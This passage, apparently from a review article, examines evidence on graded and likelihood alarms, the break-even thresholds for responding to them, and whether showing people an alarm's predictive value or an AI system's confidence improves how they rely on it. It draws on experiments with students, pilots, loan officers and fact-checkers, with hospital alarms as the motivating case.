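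Ignoring warnings also had a drawback in this experiment. When the first fault was present, the readings for the second could mislead, so students needed to know about the first to judge the second. Students with a graded alarm for the first fault and a binary one for the second tended not to check the first fault's readings, and then had more trouble deciding whether to respond to the second alarm. Similarly, a nurse who skips a low-grade alarm saves a trip but could miss seeing something about the patient that would help with the next alarm.

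### When many true alarms are yellow

In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, 14 of the 18 real faults set off the red alarm, so a student could ignore every yellow alarm and still catch most of the faults. That was possible because the simulated detector was extremely good, with a *d′* of almost 4. Researchers in Berlin used a weaker detector.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people on the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues had used for their experiments on checking. In each block of 100 containers, the detector gave 68 alerts, of which 43% were true. Half of the participants received all the alerts as red alarms. The others received 16 red alarms, with a PPV of 88%, and 52 amber warnings that the product was "possibly" faulty, with a PPV of 29%. Half of each group could check a container before acting.

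People who couldn't check answered about 70% of the binary alarms. With the graded system, they answered 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the warnings, for 47% of alerts overall. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often correct, rather than removing it. People also trusted the graded system more. The researchers think this is because a warning indicates only a possible problem, so people don't count it as an error when nothing is wrong.

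People made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system, but the type of error matters too. About 14 of the 29 true alerts were red and 15 were amber. Participants who couldn't check had no way to tell a true warning from a false one, so the response rates imply roughly these results for each block of 100 containers:

| | Needless responses | Missed events | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm, 70% answered | 27 | 10 | 37 |
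| Graded alarm, 99% of red and 31% of amber answered | 13 | 12 | 25 |

By this calculation, the only benefit was fewer needless responses. People caught a few more events by responding to nearly every red alarm, but missed at least as many others by ignoring two-thirds of the warnings. Wiczorek and Manzey write that this pattern reduced both needless responses and missed events, but the response rates they report don't seem to support that.

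In a second 2014 paper from the group, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found a similar result. They gave 44 students the same task with no way of checking. Students with graded alarms made fewer needless responses than those with the binary alarm, but they missed about as many events. The researchers note that misses are the more serious error for safety.

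### When the grades make little difference

In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people who could check their alerts made equally few errors with the binary and graded systems. With the binary system, they checked 92% of alarms and acted on 1% without checking. They treated the graded system's warnings the same way, but acted on 63% of its red alarms without checking. This gave them more time for their other task, ordering chemicals, and they completed more orders. For a nurse, this would mean going straight to the patient for a red alarm and looking at the screen first for a yellow one.

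That benefit may not be robust. In a later pair of studies, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checks take longer and found no advantage for graded alarms over binary ones. This is surprising, since a colour that saves people a check should help more when checks take longer. Changing the proportions of alert types also did not affect performance.

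The best-known null result comes from Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments with student pilots. Besides the binary alert described earlier, each pilot used one with a middle grade, shown by an amber border or the spoken word "traffic". The researchers expected this to help pilots divide their attention, because they could leave the main task at once for a serious alert and take longer over a doubtful one. The middle grade had no general effect on how fast or how accurately pilots detected conflicts. In the first experiment, pilots had about 7% more tracking error on the main task with the graded alert, and they responded more slowly when that task was difficult. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with the graded alert when the main task was difficult.

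The reason may be that a red alert gave pilots almost no more information than the binary alert did, and an amber alert meant roughly an even chance of a conflict. This explanation comes from comparing the counts of true and false alerts with those from two other experiments in the table.

| Experiment | PPV of binary alarm | PPV of lower grade | PPV of top grade | True alerts in top grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
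| Bustamante and Bliss | 18% | 5% | 88% | 14 of 18 |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 43% | 29% | 88% | about 14 of 29 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, neutral | 78% | 48% | 81% | 30 of 40 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, liberal | 72% | 50% | 71% | 30 of 40 |

People benefited most where the grades were far apart and the top grade contained most of the true alerts. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the table is only suggestive, but it makes the null result less puzzling. Colcombe's dissertation, advised by Wickens, also reports that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold. It comes from the same research programme, so it provides only weak independent confirmation.

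The quality of the detector limits how far apart the grades can be, which puts clinical systems at a disadvantage. The accuracy Tuttle and colleagues found for the sepsis model corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.5 if the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. With that *d′* and the same rate of sepsis, a red grade with a PPV of 88%, as in the experiments, would require a threshold so high that red alerts caught fewer than one sepsis case in 200. A red grade with a PPV of 50% would catch about one in nine. The remaining cases would trigger a yellow alert or no alert. We can therefore infer little from Bustamante and Bliss's results about what grades would do for a sepsis alert.

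### A higher threshold instead of more grades

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had a further question, which was whether more grades would help more. One of their groups had a binary alarm, one had the three-stage system (green, yellow and red) and one had a four-stage system in which the yellow warnings were split in two. The sorting looked like this:

| Grade in the four-stage system | Alerts | True | PPV | Average number answered |
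|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, "too high" | 16 | 14 | 88% | 16 |
| Amber, "probably too high" | 18 | 9 | 50% | 12 |
| Yellow, "potentially too high" | 34 | 6 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with four stages than with three, and fewer with three than with the binary alarm. But the researchers noticed that students with the four-stage system responded to nearly all the red alerts, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones. They might have been treating yellow the same as green. If so, the benefit came from acting as if the system had a single, higher threshold, and a binary alarm with that threshold should work just as well.

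The Berlin laboratory published a test of this idea in 2020, with 60 students in four groups. Three groups had the same systems as before. The fourth had a binary alarm with its threshold set where the four-stage system divides yellow from amber, so this alarm sounded about half as often and just under 70% of its alarms were true. The fourth group missed significantly fewer events than each of the other three, although its alarm missed the most. It also had the highest combined sensitivity, the *d′* of person and alarm together. The four-stage system beat the ordinary binary alarm on combined sensitivity but not on missed events. The three-stage system did not significantly beat the ordinary binary alarm on either measure.

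The two papers probably report one experiment, with a fourth group added in the 2020 analysis. The detector's *d′* (1.7), the base rate (30%), the number of alerts and every PPV are the same in both, and the mean ages are 26.30 and 26.27. The 2020 analysis covers 59 students, and removing the new group of 15 leaves 44, the number in the earlier paper. The 2020 paper also indicates that its data were several years old, because it describes a study the laboratory presented in 2014 as using data collected shortly after its own. The descriptions differ slightly, with five seconds to respond in one and six in the other, for example, and neither paper says whether the participants overlap.

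If the two papers used the same data, the evidence that three-stage alarms lead to better decisions than binary alarms depends on the analysis. The first paper compared the average number of wrong decisions and found a clear advantage for the three-stage alarm. The second compared ranks, because the spread of results differed greatly between groups, and the advantage was not significant.

The fourth group's high combined sensitivity is good evidence that people follow an alarm more consistently when most of its signals are true, but it also doesn't show that the higher threshold is in the right place. Every student in the group had the same number of misses and the same number of needless responses, presumably because they all answered every alarm and did nothing when the light was green. They had no other information about the containers, so they could at best match the detector's own *d′*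 of 1.7, and they did. A student who answered every alert from the *ordinary* binary alarm would also have had a *d′* of about 1.7, because *d′* does not depend on where the threshold is. The other groups lost sensitivity by answering some alerts of a given colour and ignoring others.

### How bad is a miss?

The right threshold depends on how serious a miss is compared with a needless response. Participants in the Berlin experiments lost two points for either error. The table works through the design for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, first with the two errors weighted equally and then with a miss counting ten times as much as a needless response.

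| Policy | Needless responses | Missed events | Cost, errors equal | Cost, a miss counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 68 alerts | 39 | 1 | 40 | 49 |
| Answer red and amber (same as the higher threshold) | 11 | 7 | 18 | 81 |
| Answer red only | 2 | 16 | 18 | 162 |

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the last two policies tie at 18, because half of the amber alerts are true and answering them does as much harm as ignoring them. Answering every alert is more than twice as bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, answering every alert is clearly best. It becomes the best policy once a miss is more than about 4.7 times as bad. Of the 34 yellow alerts, 28 are false and six are true, so at that ratio answering them all does as much harm as ignoring them all.

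These are ideal policies. We can estimate what people actually did in a similar way from the average responses that Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk reported, if we assume that people chose at random which alerts of the same colour to act on and ignored the green ones.

| System and behaviour | Needless responses | Missed events | Cost, errors equal | Cost, a miss counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary alarm, 38 of 68 answered | 22 | 14 | 36 | 160 |
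| Three stages, all red and 12 of 52 yellow answered | 11 | 13 | 23 | 136 |
| Four stages, all red, 12 of 18 amber and 1 of 34 yellow answered | 9 | 10 | 19 | 107 |
| Higher threshold, every alarm answered | 11 | 7 | 18 | 81 |

Even when a miss counts ten times as much, the higher threshold still gives a lower error score than students achieved with the other three systems. The ordinary binary alarm could have given a score of 49, but students ignored so many of its alerts that the score would have been about 160. (The scores are calculated from unrounded figures.)

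Raising the threshold is not always the right choice for a hospital. The students lost the same number of points for both errors, so they were right to ignore the yellow alerts. They might have answered many more if misses had lost them ten times as many points. A hospital can also raise compliance in other ways, such as a firm rule that someone answers every alert. And the higher threshold misses six events that the ordinary alarm would have signalled. Even if staff answer every alert, its cost can't fall below 81 unless they find events without the alarm's help.

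A graded display still shows those six events, but only as yellow alerts, which people readily learn to ignore. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, staff should respond to any alert with more than a 9% chance of being true. Yellow alerts have an 18% chance, so a display that leads staff to dismiss them does harm, even though most yellow alerts are false.

The Berlin researchers recommend higher thresholds where nobody can check an alarm. They accept that few designers will choose a system that misses more events on its own, partly because the designers could be held responsible for the consequences, so they suggest the four-stage alarm as a compromise. They think medicine may be an exception, because a patient's condition usually changes gradually, so a stricter limit would delay an alarm instead of suppressing it. That is plausible for a slow decline, but in the recovery-room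 trial described earlier, a stricter oxygen alarm left more patients with low oxygen for over a minute, and some patients on opioids need a quick response.

### A model of graded blood-pressure alarms

A 2015 mathematical model of hospital alarms for low systolic blood pressure shows the same trade-off. It assumes that clinicians follow probability matching exactly, and includes no data on how they actually responded. With the alarm set at 90 mmHg, clinicians in the model respond to only 8.6% of alarms. With a lower limit, they respond to a larger share, but more patients never set off an alarm. The model's best compromise is 77 mmHg.

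The model then limits how many alarms clinicians can answer, and compares an ordinary alarm with a tiered one that shows how far the pressure has fallen. The tiers significantly improve the chance of rescuing patients, because clinicians can reserve their few responses for patients with the lowest pressures.

The second result is more believable than the first. Anyone who can't answer every alarm will do better with some guide to which ones to answer first, whatever their exact habits. The figure of 77 mmHg depends heavily on the assumption of probability matching, which did not hold for most of the students that Manzey and colleagues tested. If nurses glance at the patient or repeat the measurement when the alarm sounds at 90 mmHg, there is little reason to lower the limit so far.

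### How many grades are useful?

More grades carry more information, and a person who used it perfectly could never do worse with four grades than with three. In practice, the benefit of adding grades seems to level off quickly. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five grades with 48 participants, who made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five than with three. Four and five did not differ significantly. In an older experiment (Shurtleff, 1991), people classified shapes as friend or foe using a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight grades. They did better with four and with eight grades than with the binary alarm, but the three graded alarms did not differ from each other.

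These counts include the green stage, so "four stages" means three grades of alert. The useful number of stages also depends on how many options a person has. Someone who can only act or not act only needs to know whether the chance of an event is above or below the break-even point. A nurse who can go at once, look at the screen first or carry on working has three options, so she or he can use two dividing lines.

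An exact probability, such as "37%", is the finest form of grading. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people make better decisions with coarser information. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some had only the application. Some also saw a computer model's score as a probability. Others saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

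The group with the 50% cut-off did best. They were four percentage points more accurate than people who saw the full probability and six points more accurate than people with no score, and they took about 7% less time than the probability group. The choice of cut-off mattered, because the groups with cut-offs of 30% and 70% did less well.

Giving people less information can help when they misjudge what the full information means. Suppose a score of 55% justifies approving a loan, but a cautious loan officer would refuse at 55% and approve at 80%. If the display shows only "above 50%", the officer can't tell the two cases apart and approves both. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cut-off is approximately the score at which a perfectly rational person with no other information would change their decision.

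That is the break-even point. It was 50% for the loan specialists because both errors counted equally. In the chemical plant, with a miss counting ten times as much as a false alarm, it would be 9%, which lies between the green and yellow stages. Reducing the four stages to two at that point reproduces the ordinary binary alarm, whose alerts students often ignored. So the argument for a two-level signal does not by itself favour a high threshold, and a low one works only if people act on the alerts.

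Two features of the loan experiment limit how far its results apply to alarms. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the model had, whereas a nurse can often see things that a monitor can't. They also had to decide on every application, so they never had to choose between attending to the signal and doing other work. The specialists also differed widely from one another. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that about 45% of them would have done better with a different cut-off, and that choosing one for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average. Adjusting a bedside alarm to each nurse would be harder to justify, because several people answer the same monitor.

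### Likelihood and severity

All of this assumes that a higher grade means a greater chance that the event is real. Many hospital monitors, including the neonatal ones mentioned earlier, grade severity instead. The two grades differ most for alarms such as ventricular tachycardia, which a severity display puts in its top grade. A likelihood display would put most ventricular tachycardia alarms in its bottom grade, since only 0.3% were actionable in the adult intensive care data.

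The break-even calculation depends on both the chance of an event and the harm from missing it, so neither a likelihood grade nor a severity grade is enough to decide what to do. With a 0.3% chance, a nurse should answer if a miss is more than about 330 times as bad as a needless trip, which is easily true of an untreated lethal rhythm. A nurse might ignore such an alarm if it showed only the likelihood. If it showed only the severity, the nurse would not know that the alarm is nearly always false and could not tell the rare real one from the rest.

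The experiments don't separate likelihood from urgency very well. Bustamante and Bliss marked the alarms that were more likely to be true with the word "DANGER", the colour red and a higher tone, which also suggest urgency. They cite earlier work in which an alarm's PPV influenced people much more than its apparent urgency. Ragsdale and colleagues deliberately combined likelihood and urgency, so their results can't show which one students responded to. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the grade depended on how close the other aircraft would pass. A closer pass is both more certain to count as a conflict and more dangerous, so Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that the alert was really a likelihood alarm.

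Wiczorek and Manzey also distinguish likelihood alarms from alarms that escalate. A collision warning in a car may begin as a caution and become an alarm as the gap closes, so its grades follow one event over time. A likelihood alarm grades each case once. An oximeter with a yellow limit at 90% and a red one at 85% would combine the two types. If sensor errors mostly produced small dips, a red reading would be more likely to be real than a yellow one. It would also be more serious if real, and it would often come a minute after a yellow reading in the same patient. A nurse who waits for red is therefore choosing to respond later to some patients, whereas a student who ignored a yellow container had no later chance to respond to it.

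The blood-pressure model also mixes severity with likelihood, since its tiers show how far the pressure has dropped. This works for blood pressure because a very low reading is usually both more dangerous and more likely to need treatment. It would work badly where a fault can produce extreme readings. For example, a disconnected sensor can show a heart rate of zero, the most severe reading possible, in a patient who is sitting up and talking.

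## Does telling people how accurate a system is improve their reliance?

A hospital could tell its staff an alarm's PPV without changing the alarm, and this might correct a mistaken view of the alarms in general. In experiments outside medicine, whether such information helped depended a good deal on which figure people were given.

### Which figure should people get?

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave three groups of 20 students different figures about the same automatic threat detector. The students did the drone simulation that Schuler later used, in which they had to stop tracking a moving circle to check photographs for hidden people. In each trial, tracking earned up to 10 points and detection up to 5. Each student completed 50 trials with a poorer detector and 50 with a better one.

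| Group | Figures for poorer detector | Figures for better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | PPV 54%, NPV 92% | PPV 78%, NPV 97% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

Before starting, students practised calculating their own kind of figure until they got it right. The figure then stayed on screen throughout. The researchers did not tell the students that a threat was present in 30% of trials.

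In the results below, the number before each slash is for the poorer detector and the number after it is for the better one.

| | Predictive values | Overall accuracy | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 100 | 53 / 72 | 53 / 77 | 59 / 70 |
| Alarms followed without checking | 18% / 48% | 32% / 58% | 33% / 55% |
| Silences left unchecked | 84% / 91% | 47% / 80% | 38% / 60% |
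| Detection accuracy | 86% / 91% | 84% / 90% | 85% / 90% |
| Total points per trial | 11.0 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 12.2 | 9.9 / 11.4 |

The kind of accuracy figure students were given made no significant difference to trust, compliance or detection accuracy, but it did affect reliance on silence and the total score. The reported test statistics imply that it accounted for about 28% of the variation in reliance between students, after allowing for their tracking skill, and about 18% of the variation in total score. Both are large effects by the usual standards. Students who knew the predictive values or the overall accuracy scored significantly higher than those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates, by roughly 0.7 to 1 point per trial.

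The higher scores came from tracking. The poorer detector was silent in 26 of the 50 trials, and a threat was present in only two of those 26. The checking rates in Schuler's later reanalysis of the data imply that students given predictive values checked about four of the silent trials, while students given hit and correct-rejection rates checked about 16. Every check took them away from the tracking display.

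### Why a hit rate is hard to use

The PPV is the probability that an alarm is true, which is what a user needs to know when one sounds. A user given the hit rate must combine it with the false-alarm rate and the base rate to work out this probability. For the poorer detector, the odds of a threat before any alarm were 3 to 7. An alarm multiplied those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (87 ÷ 31, or about 2.8), giving odds of about 6 to 5 and a PPV of 54%. Few people could work this out during a ten-second trial, and these students would first have had to estimate the base rate.

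Du and colleagues call this difference "directness". They add that overall accuracy is easier to use than a hit rate but less specific than the predictive values, because it is the same number for alarms and silences.

Students may have read the figures they were shown as the chance that the system was right when it was silent. A student who mistook the correct-rejection rate of 69% for the NPV would think that a threat was present in 31% of silences, when the true figure was 8%. Someone who applied the overall accuracy of 74% to silences would put it at 26%. The pattern of reliance fits this explanation. Students left 84% of silences unchecked when the figure they could apply to silence was 92%, 47% when it was 74%, and 38% when it was 69%. The order was the same with the better detector. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and the students had practised the definitions.

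Overall accuracy did almost as well as the predictive values in this experiment but would probably do much worse on a ward. With a base rate of 30%, an accuracy of 74% is not very far from a PPV of 54%. If events made up 2% of cases, the same detector would still be right 69% of the time, but only 5% of its alarms would be true. A nurse who took 69% as the chance that an alarm was true would greatly overestimate that chance.

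### Was the reliance really appropriate?

Du and colleagues judged reliance by comparing it with the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are safe. They argue that if 92% of silences are safe, a person should leave about 92% of them unchecked. But this is probability matching, and the students couldn't tell which silences were unsafe.

The scoring rules provide a better standard. Checking a silence that had an 8% chance of hiding a threat could gain at most 0.4 points on average. If each check lost anywhere near the four or so points it did in Schuler's experiment, the best policy was never to check a silence. The students given predictive values also came closest to that policy, so the main finding holds under either standard.

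Students given predictive values responded less well to alarms, which they still checked too often. With the poorer detector, checking an alarm instead of following it could gain at most 2.3 points, yet these students checked about three-quarters of the alarms, and the other groups checked about two-thirds. Some students said that tracking was boring and that they preferred to look at the photographs, even if this was not the best strategy.

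Practice didn't help everyone either. Schuler compared the two halves of each 50-trial session and counted the students who responded to at least 90% of silences the same way, either checking them or leaving them unchecked. With the poorer detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values left nearly all silences unchecked by the second half. Among students given hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who checked nearly all silences rose from six to 11, a move away from the best policy even though they received feedback after every trial.

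### Is a figure better than no figure?

Every student in Du's experiment was given some figure for the system's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether giving a figure is better than giving none. Several other experiments included people who were given no figure, or compared their results with those of such people.

One group of studies concerned combat identification, in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal and a friendly soldier's equipment replies. A reply reliably identifies a friend. Without a reply, the device shows "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told half of their participants how often "unknown" was a correct warning, which is a PPV. According to Du and colleagues, this had a positive effect on trust and reliance. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military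 research, adds that users' trust guided how they used such a system, even though that trust was not always well calibrated.

Du and colleagues also describe two studies in which some people were told a system's overall accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had people search 200 slides for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an aid, then told half of them how many errors the aid had made. Those people rated the aid more favourably, but this finding concerns their opinion of the aid, not their performance. In a 2016 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, people supervised four drones that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew how often the drones were right used a better strategy and performed better.

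Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants what was essentially a hit rate, describing it as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They found no sign that this improved trust or performance. The evidence is weak because they compared their participants with those of an earlier study, but the result agrees with Du's.

Schuler made a more direct comparison, with 78 students doing the drone task. One group saw no figures, one saw the predictive values as percentages, and one saw them as frequencies (counts of cases). The PPV was 67% and the NPV was 75%.

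| | No figures | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences left unchecked, first 25 trials | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Silences left unchecked, last 25 trials | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Points per trial, first 25 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Points per trial, last 25 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

The figures did not significantly affect the total score or average reliance, but they did affect how many students adopted a consistent policy. In the last 25 trials, ten of the 26 students given frequencies almost never checked when the alarm was silent, compared with five given percentages and four given no figures. Students given figures also seemed to settle into their behaviour slightly sooner.

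This result is discouraging, but disclosure had little chance to help in this experiment. The PPV and NPV were so close that knowing them gave students little reason to treat alarms and silences differently. Students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, so those without figures could soon work out how good the detector was. Nurses often get no such feedback, so a stated figure might be more useful on a ward. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because the data for the group without figures came from Schuler's earlier experiment.

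### When experience contradicts the figure

People who use a system for long enough form their own view of its accuracy, which may differ from what they have been told. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested this in two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was right 60% of the time, some 75% and some 90%.

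At first, people expected the accuracy they had been told. After the first day, those told 90% had corrected their estimates to about the true level, but those told 60% kept underestimating the aid to the end. The groups still used the aid in much the same way, so the false statements had little effect on behaviour.

It is not obvious why the low estimate lasted longer. These people did not avoid the system, so Lee and See's point that people who avoid a system have fewer chances to see it work does not explain the result. Perhaps they took each error as confirming the low figure and paid less attention to the correct responses. The result suggests that hospital staff who are given a figure that is too low, including one that has become outdated, could find it hard to correct through experience alone.

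Experience can also mislead, especially about rare events. The "description–experience gap" is the difference between the choices people make after reading the odds and the choices they make after learning the odds by trial. In experiments with simple gambles, people who learn from experience typically give a rare outcome too little weight, partly because they may never encounter it. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to computer warnings about phishing.

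If 5% of clinical alarms are true, a nurse who follows up 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding no true ones, and might reasonably conclude that the alarms are useless. A stated PPV of 5% would correct this, and responding would still be worthwhile if a missed event is more than 19 times as bad as a needless response. At a PPV of 50%, the nurse would hardly need the figure, because following up 20 alarms would make the rate fairly clear.

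### Explaining why the system errs

Designers can explain why a system makes mistakes instead of saying how often it does. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, again using slides that might contain a camouflaged soldier. Students at first considered the automatic aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

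The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. It made people more forgiving of the aid's errors without making them better at judging the aid. This would help where people underuse a good system, but do harm where they already rely too much on a poor one.

Explaining why false alarms happen could help a nurse more when they can see the cause, such as a patient moving. A nurse in another room may only take the explanation as a general reason to excuse false alarms.

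### Confidence in each case

One form of likelihood display shows the system's confidence in each case instead of a single accuracy figure for the whole system. In the best-known aviation study (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and recommend a response. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence as it changed during the flight.

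The pilots who received changing confidence information had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The information therefore changed both behaviour and outcomes in people with relevant expertise.

The design of the display also matters. In a follow-up to the combat-identification work, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed predictive values as a pie chart or a mesh pattern, either with the aid's answer or separately from it. Bryant describes what appears to be the same experiment. People relied more appropriately on the aid when the reliability information was part of its answer. They also distinguished targets better when the graphic itself degraded as reliability fell. A soldier or nurse can easily overlook a number in another part of the screen.

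Not every such display has worked. Du and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings around simulated sonar contacts showed how likely each was to be a target. The rings did not make people better overall at telling targets from noise.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared telling people an AI system's overall accuracy with telling them its confidence in each case. They recruited 272 people online to predict from facts such as age, job and education whether a person earned more than $80,000. Participants made 40 predictions after ten practice ones, and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI system was right in 80% of cases.

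| What participants had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's recommendation | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and only they exceeded the 80% they could have scored by always following the AI.

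Telling people the AI was 80% accurate raised the odds that they followed it by 31%, compared with showing only the recommendation. The increase was about the same size whether the AI was right or wrong, so the figure did not help people choose when to follow it. The increase was statistically significant only when the AI was right.

Seeing the AI's confidence in each case did help participants decide when to follow it, as long as the confidence was informative. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had chosen these eight so that its confidence was low in four and high in four. Compared with people who saw only the recommendation, those who also saw the confidence followed the wrong recommendations less often when confidence was low, but more often when it was high. Their answers to questions about the AI, including whether they trusted it, did not differ significantly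 from those of the other groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed these effects.

The size of the benefit depends on which cases the researchers selected. If a real system were confident in most of its errors, showing its confidence could do more harm than good. In their statistical tests, the researchers compared each group's score with that of a separately recruited group without AI. They did not directly test whether showing confidence was better than showing only the recommendation.

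### When displayed confidence makes decisions worse

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found harm of this kind in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. They asked 135 online participants to classify 192 blurred or distorted images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the AI's top choice, while others saw its confidence in each of the 16 categories as shades of green. Each participant worked with one of three AI systems.

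| AI system | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of changing one's answer | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| About as good as people | 41% higher | No significant effect |
| Better than people | 30% lower | 14% higher |

Participants improved on their first answers in every condition, so even the worst AI was useful, but they did better with that AI when they could not see its confidence. With the best AI, seeing its confidence led them to change their answers less often, particularly when they were already sure, and they ended up with more correct answers.

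The researchers suspect that the worst AI's confidence was misleading. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the other two systems' did. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and misleading confidence, because the same system had both. The display's shades of green also showed participants alternative answers as well as the AI's confidence. Some may have switched to the AI's second or third choice, which people who saw only its top choice could not do.

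### Overconfidence in one's own judgment

People may give too little weight to a system's stated confidence even when it is accurate and well presented. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this in a large fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, updated August 2026). Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of statements marked 80% were true, and they explained this to participants.

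The first stage involved 1,501 people, and about 2,000 others took part in the second, which compared several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People with one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people with its probability decide the rest | 74.9% |

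Seeing the AI's probability clearly improved people's accuracy, but they would have done slightly better still by always following it. People did better than the AI when it was unsure. In the first stage, they were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%, where following it would have been no better than chance. This gain was smaller than their loss on statements where the AI was confident. They would have done better to follow the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

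Three levels worked as well as the exact probability, which supports the earlier evidence that people need only a few grades. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists did best with two levels. This may be because they had nothing to add to the computer's information, while the fact-checkers could look things up and needed to know when this was worthwhile. The fact-checkers spent slightly less time on each statement when they had a probability (44.6 seconds instead of 48.3), but this had little effect on the quality of their judgments.

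There are two possible reasons for giving an AI too little weight. People may underestimate the AI, or they may overestimate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues separated these by estimating how much people's final answers depended on the AI's probability and how much on their own evidence. In a simplified version of their model,

final odds = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (odds from own evidence)^1.6.

Both exponents should be 1 if the two sources are independent and half the statements are true. The AI's exponent was only a little below 1, but the exponent for people's own evidence was far above 1.

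Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, while a person's own search justifies only a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. Combining them correctly gives odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% chance. With the exponents above, the person arrives at 44% and wrongly rejects the AI's answer, which can happen even if they don't distrust the AI.

Participants' answers showed the same overconfidence more directly, as 29% of the statements they called certainly false in the first stage were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' underestimate of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. These estimates assume that everyone combined information in the same way, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. An earlier study involving some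 of the same researchers found instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves.

Better information about the AI would do little good for people like the fact-checkers, because their view of it was already about right. They needed to know more about their own accuracy. Overconfidence also does more harm as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with internet access, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would get only 83.0% right, assuming they responded to those probabilities as people did to the older model's.

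Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried taking people's own accuracy into account. Their system inferred the rules a person used to predict other people's incomes, let the person correct those rules, and used them to estimate how likely the person was to be right in each new case. It then compared this estimate with the AI's chance of being right. One version displayed both figures, and two others used the comparison to change how or when they offered advice.

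In an experiment with 293 people, all three versions led to more appropriate use of the AI than showing its confidence alone, especially when its advice was wrong. The human-AI pairs also made better decisions. However, participants answered most questions about their perceptions and experience similarly, whichever version they used.

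## What do clinicians do when shown a probability or a confidence level?

Most people in those experiments were predicting incomes, checking facts or sorting pictures, and no patient depended on the result. Researchers could test whether the same information helps in a hospital by giving two groups of clinicians the same alert, printing its PPV or the patient's risk on only one version, and comparing what the groups did. Two PubMed searches, one for alerts tested with and without such a figure and one for likelihood-graded alarms tested with nurses, found no such study among their top results, though a deeper search might. The nearest evidence comes from a few trials in which researchers either showed or hid a complete risk estimate, and from studies of diagnostic advice.

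### Showing a risk estimate or hiding it

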